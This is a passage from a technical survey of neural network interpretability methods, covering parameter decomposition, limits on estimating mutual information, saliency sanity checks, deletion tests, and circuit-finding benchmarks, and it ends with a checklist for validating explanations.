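An information limit can also apply to the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of the data is the shortest. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the weights as a sum of components, each of which should implement one mechanism. A stored fact such as "The sky is blue" might be a single component spread over several layers.

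APD trains the components to add up to the original weights, with each input needing as few components as possible and each component being simple. Using few components shortens the description. For example, if an input uses three of 1,000 components, naming them takes at most about 30 bits. APD encourages short descriptions through its training losses rather than by counting bits directly. One of these losses penalises components for spanning more layers or directions than necessary.

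APD uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to estimate how important each component is for a given input. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. On three small artificial models with known mechanisms, APD recovered the mechanisms with only small errors. One of these models had to represent more features than it had dimensions.

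*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces APD's gradient attributions because they are often poor estimates of causal importance. APD also required the user to choose the number of active components in advance, and each component took as much memory as the whole network. SPD uses smaller pieces, each confined to one weight matrix. For each piece, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, and trains the predictions so that the output stays the same while g is as low as possible.

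An importance of 0 means that reducing a piece by any amount, or removing it completely, should leave the output unchanged. Because SPD reduces many pieces at once, it can detect duplicates that testing one piece at a time would miss. SPD still uses gradients to train its predictions, but no longer uses them to measure importance.

SPD recovered the mechanisms in the same artificial models and in two harder ones that APD struggled with. But random reductions can miss rare combinations. In one trial, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that 20 particular pieces with an importance of 0 all shrink by more than half. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters (2026)* introduces a successor, VPD, which adds a search for the most damaging combinations and another loss that encourages simplicity. It extends the approach to language models, whereas earlier work had decomposed no more than parts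 of a larger model.

### Which methods have reached generators

Most of the experiments with these methods did not involve a generative model.

| Method | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck attribution | Bits at each position | Image classifiers; BERT as a text classifier |
| M2IB and TIB | Map of retained information | CLIP's image and text encoders |
| Reveal-IG | Change in output divided among inputs | Image classifiers; regression on tables |
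| APD and SPD | Components of the weights | Small artificial models |
| VPD | Components of the weights | Language models |

Applying the bottleneck to a language model would be fairly simple in principle, because predicting the next token is a form of classification. The chosen token would replace the class label, and the earlier tokens would stay fixed. If the user chose a token to which the model assigned a low probability, the mask could remove the evidence against it, as it did for the images that ResNet-50 misclassified. A diffusion model would also require a choice of denoising step, and a mask fitted at one step might not preserve the right information at another.

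## Checking an explanation before relying on it

A user can run four checks on an explanation before acting on it. For a figure in bits, the easiest is to try the estimator on data with a known answer. The user can also check whether an attribution map changes when the network's weights are randomized, whether removing the highlighted inputs changes the output, and whether intervening on the highlighted components changes it.

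### How many bits a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a lower bound on mutual information estimated from N samples can grow no faster than the logarithm of N if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution.

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p of, say, prompts and pictures, and the distribution q in which the two are independent. Suppose someone knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. Now mix a little of p into q:

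q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

Because q̃ is never smaller than p/N, the divergence of p from q̃ is at most ln N. But with probability at least ¼, a set of N samples from q̃ contains nothing from the added part and looks exactly like a set from q. A method that has to be right for both distributions therefore can't give a value above ln N for q, however large the true value is. For 10,000 samples, this limit is about 9.2 nats (13.3 bits).

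In practice nobody knows p exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives the same limit for someone who has only samples from both distributions. When the data are N matched pairs, McAllester and Stratos give a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 33.8 bits for 10,000 pairs. The factor of 2 arises because N samples rarely contain a repeated value if there are many more than N² possible values, so nobody can tell from the samples how many more there are. Even under this limit, guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 10¹⁴ pairs.

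An estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos recommend fitting one model to the output alone and another to the output given the second variable, then subtracting their average log losses. This is the same calculation as subtracting a language model's log-probabilities token by token. McAllester and Stratos compared this method with MINE and CPC, which train a network to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones and turn its scores into a lower bound. The table shows results in nats for Gaussian variables with 128 dimensions and 128 samples per training step.

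| True value | Subtraction | MINE | CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 4.19 | 2.57 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 9.38 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 34.56 | 4.85 |

CPC stops at 4.85 because its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is ln 128 here. An estimate that stays at this limit, and rises when the batch gets bigger, is a sure sign of this failure. The good results for subtraction somewhat overstate how well it works, since the researchers tuned every method against the right answer and gave this one a Gaussian model. However, a model of the wrong shape did almost as well.

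On text, the method gave 55 bits for English sentences paired with their German translations and −2.6 bits for shuffled pairs, which share no information. Any user can repeat this test if they retrain the estimator on the shuffled pairs. Giving Stable Diffusion the wrong captions without retraining is a different test. The model learned from matching pairs, so the average should fall below zero.

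### Estimators on problems with known answers

Real photographs can also provide tests with known answers. If two pictures of handwritten digits always show the same digit and have nothing else in common, they share log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Linking the brightness of the two pictures gives a problem with a continuous variable. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) used both constructions, along with many artificial distributions, and concluded that no type of estimator is best everywhere. The table shows some of the estimators' errors in nats. KSG is an older method based on the distances between neighbouring samples, and MINDE here is the conditional version.

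| Test | True value | MINE error | MINDE error | KSG error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same class | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | Too slow |
| Digits, linked brightness | 5.0 | 2.30 | 0.93 | Too slow |
| CIFAR-10 in 16 numbers, same class | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

For the last row, a trained network first reduced each photograph to 16 numbers. The simplest method then gave exactly the right answer, while the joint version of MINDE was off by 6.5 nats. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing data before estimating, even with neural methods. This is sensible if the compression keeps the relevant information, which is easier to ensure for a known class than for an arbitrary prompt.

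Diffusion-based estimators did best when mutual information was high and the data had many dimensions, but their estimates also depended on factors that should not affect them. For Gaussian variables with 64 dimensions and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100. After a one-to-one transformation that made each variable uniform, it estimated only 50, although the true value was still 128. With few samples, it tended to overestimate. It also never processes completely noise-free data, so it misses any dependence that the lowest noise level destroys.

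Some problems are hard for any estimator. For two Gaussian variables, raising the correlation from 0.999998 to 0.999999 adds half a bit of mutual information, so a tiny error in the correlation causes a large error in the estimate.

Two studies report better results for CPC-type estimators. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested a modified version on Gaussians, digits and film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits. Its estimates were closer to the true values than those of the alternatives, even with batches of 64, which would have limited ordinary CPC to 6 bits. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) adds confidence intervals and internal checks that can show when the chosen network is unsuitable. On a same-class problem, its method estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.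 For rectified flow, Wang and colleagues found that their estimator matched or beat four others on 40 artificial problems, but they used 100,000 training samples for each.

A good score on other problems is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a new application. A useful test has about as many dimensions and samples as the real problem, and about as many bits of information as the real problem is expected to have.

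### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back, and redrew the map at each stage. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed even with the upper layers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels to test whether the maps reflected the relationship between images and labels.

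Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were harder to judge. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a white digit on a black background remains visible after any randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly replied in the same year that the comparison had ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that the baseline forces to zero. After they corrected for both, Integrated Gradients maps from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. This resolves the statistical objection, but someone looking at the two maps may still see the same digit in both.

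Later critics questioned the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of task. For example, if the object is the only structure in an image, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it. In 2023, Binder and colleagues showed that strong activations in the lower layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output after the layers above are randomised. Even a good map should then change only partly, so the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods. The test is still useful for catching gross failures.

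The best place to start checking an information map from a diffusion model is the attention modules through which the prompt enters the denoiser. If the user sets their output to zero, the predictions with and without a word become identical, so the map should be zero everywhere. A nonzero value means there is a mistake in the code, such as different noise in the two runs. Giving those modules random weights tests the map's pattern. The orthogonal version will still be positive, because the word now disturbs the prediction at random, but the map for "dog" should no longer follow the dog. If it does, the outline comes from the image or the autoencoder. The values after randomisation are not bits, because the denoiser is no longer close to optimal.

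Information bottleneck attribution adds noise that must match the mean and spread of each unit's activations, so the user has to measure both again after changing the weights for the test. The test doesn't apply to quantities estimated only from real photographs and captions, because these don't depend on the generator.

### Removing what the map highlights

A deletion test removes inputs from the highest score to the lowest and records the model's output after each step. The area under the curve should be small. Suppose a picture has four patches and the classifier starts with a probability of 0.9. If removing the patches in that order gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the area is 0.23. The opposite order might give 0.88, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.05, with an area of 0.70. An insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds patches from the highest score to the lowest, and here a large area is better.

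Checking an explanation by removing parts of a picture is difficult because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that recognised a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random Gaussian values lowered this to 0.19, and replacing part of the background instead lowered it to 0.16. These drops correspond to 1.21 bits of pointwise information for the bird and 1.46 for the background. The damage itself probably disrupted the classifier's output, regardless of what the patch had shown.

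Retraining the classifier on masked pictures gets it used to holes, but a new problem then arises, which Rong and colleagues analysed in 2022. The shape of the mask can reveal the label. If M is the mask, X_M the remaining pixels and Y the label, the chain rule gives

I(Y; X_M, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X_M | M).

The first term on the right is the leak. Suppose a useless method always removes the left half of a cat picture and the right half of a dog picture. With equally many cats and dogs, the position of the hole alone provides the full bit of information about the class, so the retrained classifier is always right, even if the remaining pixels contain no information about the animal. Similarly, removing the ink from a picture of a handwritten 1 leaves a hole in the shape of a 1, which still reveals the digit.

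Realistic filling addresses both problems, because the picture looks normal and the outline of the hole is hard to see. Yi and colleagues trained a generative model to propose values for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the area of 24 by 24 around it. With K such proposals x̃ᵢ for patch i, the classifier's probability without the patch is approximately

p(y | x without i) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(y | x with x̃ᵢ in place of i),

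and the score of the patch is log p(y | x) minus the logarithm of this average. For the ptarmigan, the new map picked out the bird, and its deletion area fell from 0.007 to 0.002. The score can also be negative. When the classifier mistook a parachute for a balloon, the orange fabric counted as evidence for the balloon and the ropes as evidence against it.

However, filling slightly changes what the test measures. The filling model may replace feathers in the middle of the bird with similar feathers, so the patch scores close to zero even though the classifier relies on feathers. Testing larger regions helps, but the model can still put back what the user meant to remove.

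Users can apply a removal test to a language model by deleting words from the prompt and recomputing the log-probability of the original answer. For an image generator, they delete words and regenerate the picture from the same starting noise, as Kong and colleagues did in their word-omission experiment. A sentence with a missing word may be as unusual as a picture with a hole, so replacing the word with plausible alternatives is often better. Users of Integrated Gradients need such tests to predict the effect of a change, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can't be read reliably from the scores.

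### How many masked queries an explanation needs

LIME and KernelSHAP build an explanation by masking random groups of inputs, recording the model's outputs, and fitting a linear formula with one weight per input. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat this as communication over a noisy channel. The message is which k of the d inputs matter, each masked query is one use of the channel, and fitting the formula is the decoding step.

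If every set of k inputs is equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ (d choose k) bits, which is roughly k log₂(d/k) when k is much smaller than d. If a query provides at most C_max bits, the number of queries T must satisfy

T > (k / C_max) · log₂(d/k).

Below the limit, no analysis can reliably recover the set, however much computation it uses. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, one query provides at most ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where V is the signal variance and σ² is the noise variance.

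If five words in a 50-word prompt matter, there are about 2.1 million possible sets of five, so the message identifying the right set is 21 bits long. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, each query provides at most half a bit, and the user needs at least 43 queries. The approximation in the formula gives 34. Splitting the same text into 100 fragments, of which ten matter, roughly doubles the message to 44 bits, so a finer map needs more queries.

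This minimum number of queries can be far too low. A query that leaves every input in place may reveal the sum of the weights, but nothing about which inputs they belong to. Karakaya and Ercetin's capacity counts both kinds of information. In their first experiment, two of the 12 inputs matter and the limit for a single query is about 3.8 bits, so the formula gives a minimum of only two queries. Running more queries than the minimum is therefore not evidence that an explanation is right.

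That experiment compared three ways of analysing the same queries. Trying every possible pair of inputs needed the fewest queries to succeed, sparse regression (as in LIME) needed more, and ordinary regression (as in KernelSHAP) needed the most. Some failures therefore result from the method of analysis rather than from too few queries.

A second experiment divided a photograph of an astronaut into regions and used 300 queries to find the face. The recovered map matched the face well with far fewer than 150 regions, but the match collapsed as the number approached 300. This result only weakly supports the theory, because ordinary regression would show much the same pattern. It can't determine 300 weights from fewer than 300 measurements. When the researchers made inputs interact, the linear methods kept making errors even without noise. All these experiments used formulas with known answers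 as models, rather than trained networks.

A simple check for any masking method is to repeat it with new random masks. If the top-ranked inputs change, the user needs more queries or larger groups.

### Benchmarks for internal components

For claims about internal components, the test is to swap activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this into a benchmark for language models. One part of it concerns circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. A method scores every connection, and the evaluation keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Everything else receives its activations from a second prompt with a different answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

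f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the logits of the two answers, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 for the circuit, then f is 0.75.

The benchmark measures f for circuits of different sizes, starting at 0.1% of the connections. The CMD score is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. The CPR score is the area under the curve, and higher is better. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a circuit they had designed, so they could check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

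*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the private test data. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate of attribution patching to connections, and EAP-IG averages the gradients along a path. The second column of the table shows AUROC, where higher is better, and the others show CMD. The names task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

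| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations as replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| EAP, activations from second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
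| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Gradient-based methods find components that matter. But adding a path helped greatly on the names task with Qwen and made results worse on the science questions, so a user can't assume the more elaborate method is better. Comparison with the known circuit also puts the first two versions of EAP in the opposite order from the other tests. That circuit covers a single task in one specially trained model, so a method that does well on it may do less well on an ordinary model.

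On the names task with GPT-2, actual patching had a CPR of 2.30, EAP had 1.20, and EAP-IG with a path between inputs had 1.85. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Combining several gradient scores with a slower method that learns which connections to remove reached 2.43. Another team found that the scores of some connections changed sign from one sample of prompts to another, and left those connections out. This usually gave good circuits, but on one multiple-choice task with Llama the method had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG with a path between inputs.

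None of the methods in these published circuit results measures information in bits. The benchmark accepts any numerical score for each connection, so someone could submit the number of bits that an information bottleneck lets through each one. The leaderboard stayed open after the 2025 competition, so later entries may include such a method.

MIB's second part is closer to probing. A method must find the part of an activation that represents a given concept, and the evaluation swaps that part to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Mueller and colleagues found that a method trained on labelled examples did best. The features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers often use because they are easier to interpret, were no better than the individual entries of the activation.

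MIB doesn't cover image generators, and its tasks are simple. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes existing benchmarks as limited to "rudimentary and/or synthetic settings" and proposes a harder test. After a model solves an olympiad mathematics problem, a method must use the model's internals to predict whether the model would also solve altered versions. Guessing is right half the time. In early trials, a probe reached 58% (±7.5 points), which is barely distinguishable from chance, and a classifier based on the model's confidence reached 69% (±10 points).

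### Checklist

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Run the estimator on a problem of similar size with a known answer | The error is as large as the differences you want to interpret |
| Retrain the estimator on shuffled pairs | The result is clearly different from zero |
| Change the batch size, random seed and range of noise levels | The estimate follows the settings |
| Switch off the route from the prompt to the output | An information map for a word is not zero |
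| Randomise the weights, and compare signed scores | The map still shows the same object |
| Remove the top inputs, alone and in groups, with realistic replacements | Removing random inputs has as much effect |
| Repeat a masking method with new masks | The top inputs change |
| Swap the top components' activations with those from another prompt | The output changes no more than with random components |
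| Repeat the tests on new prompts | The explanation holds only for the examples used to find it |
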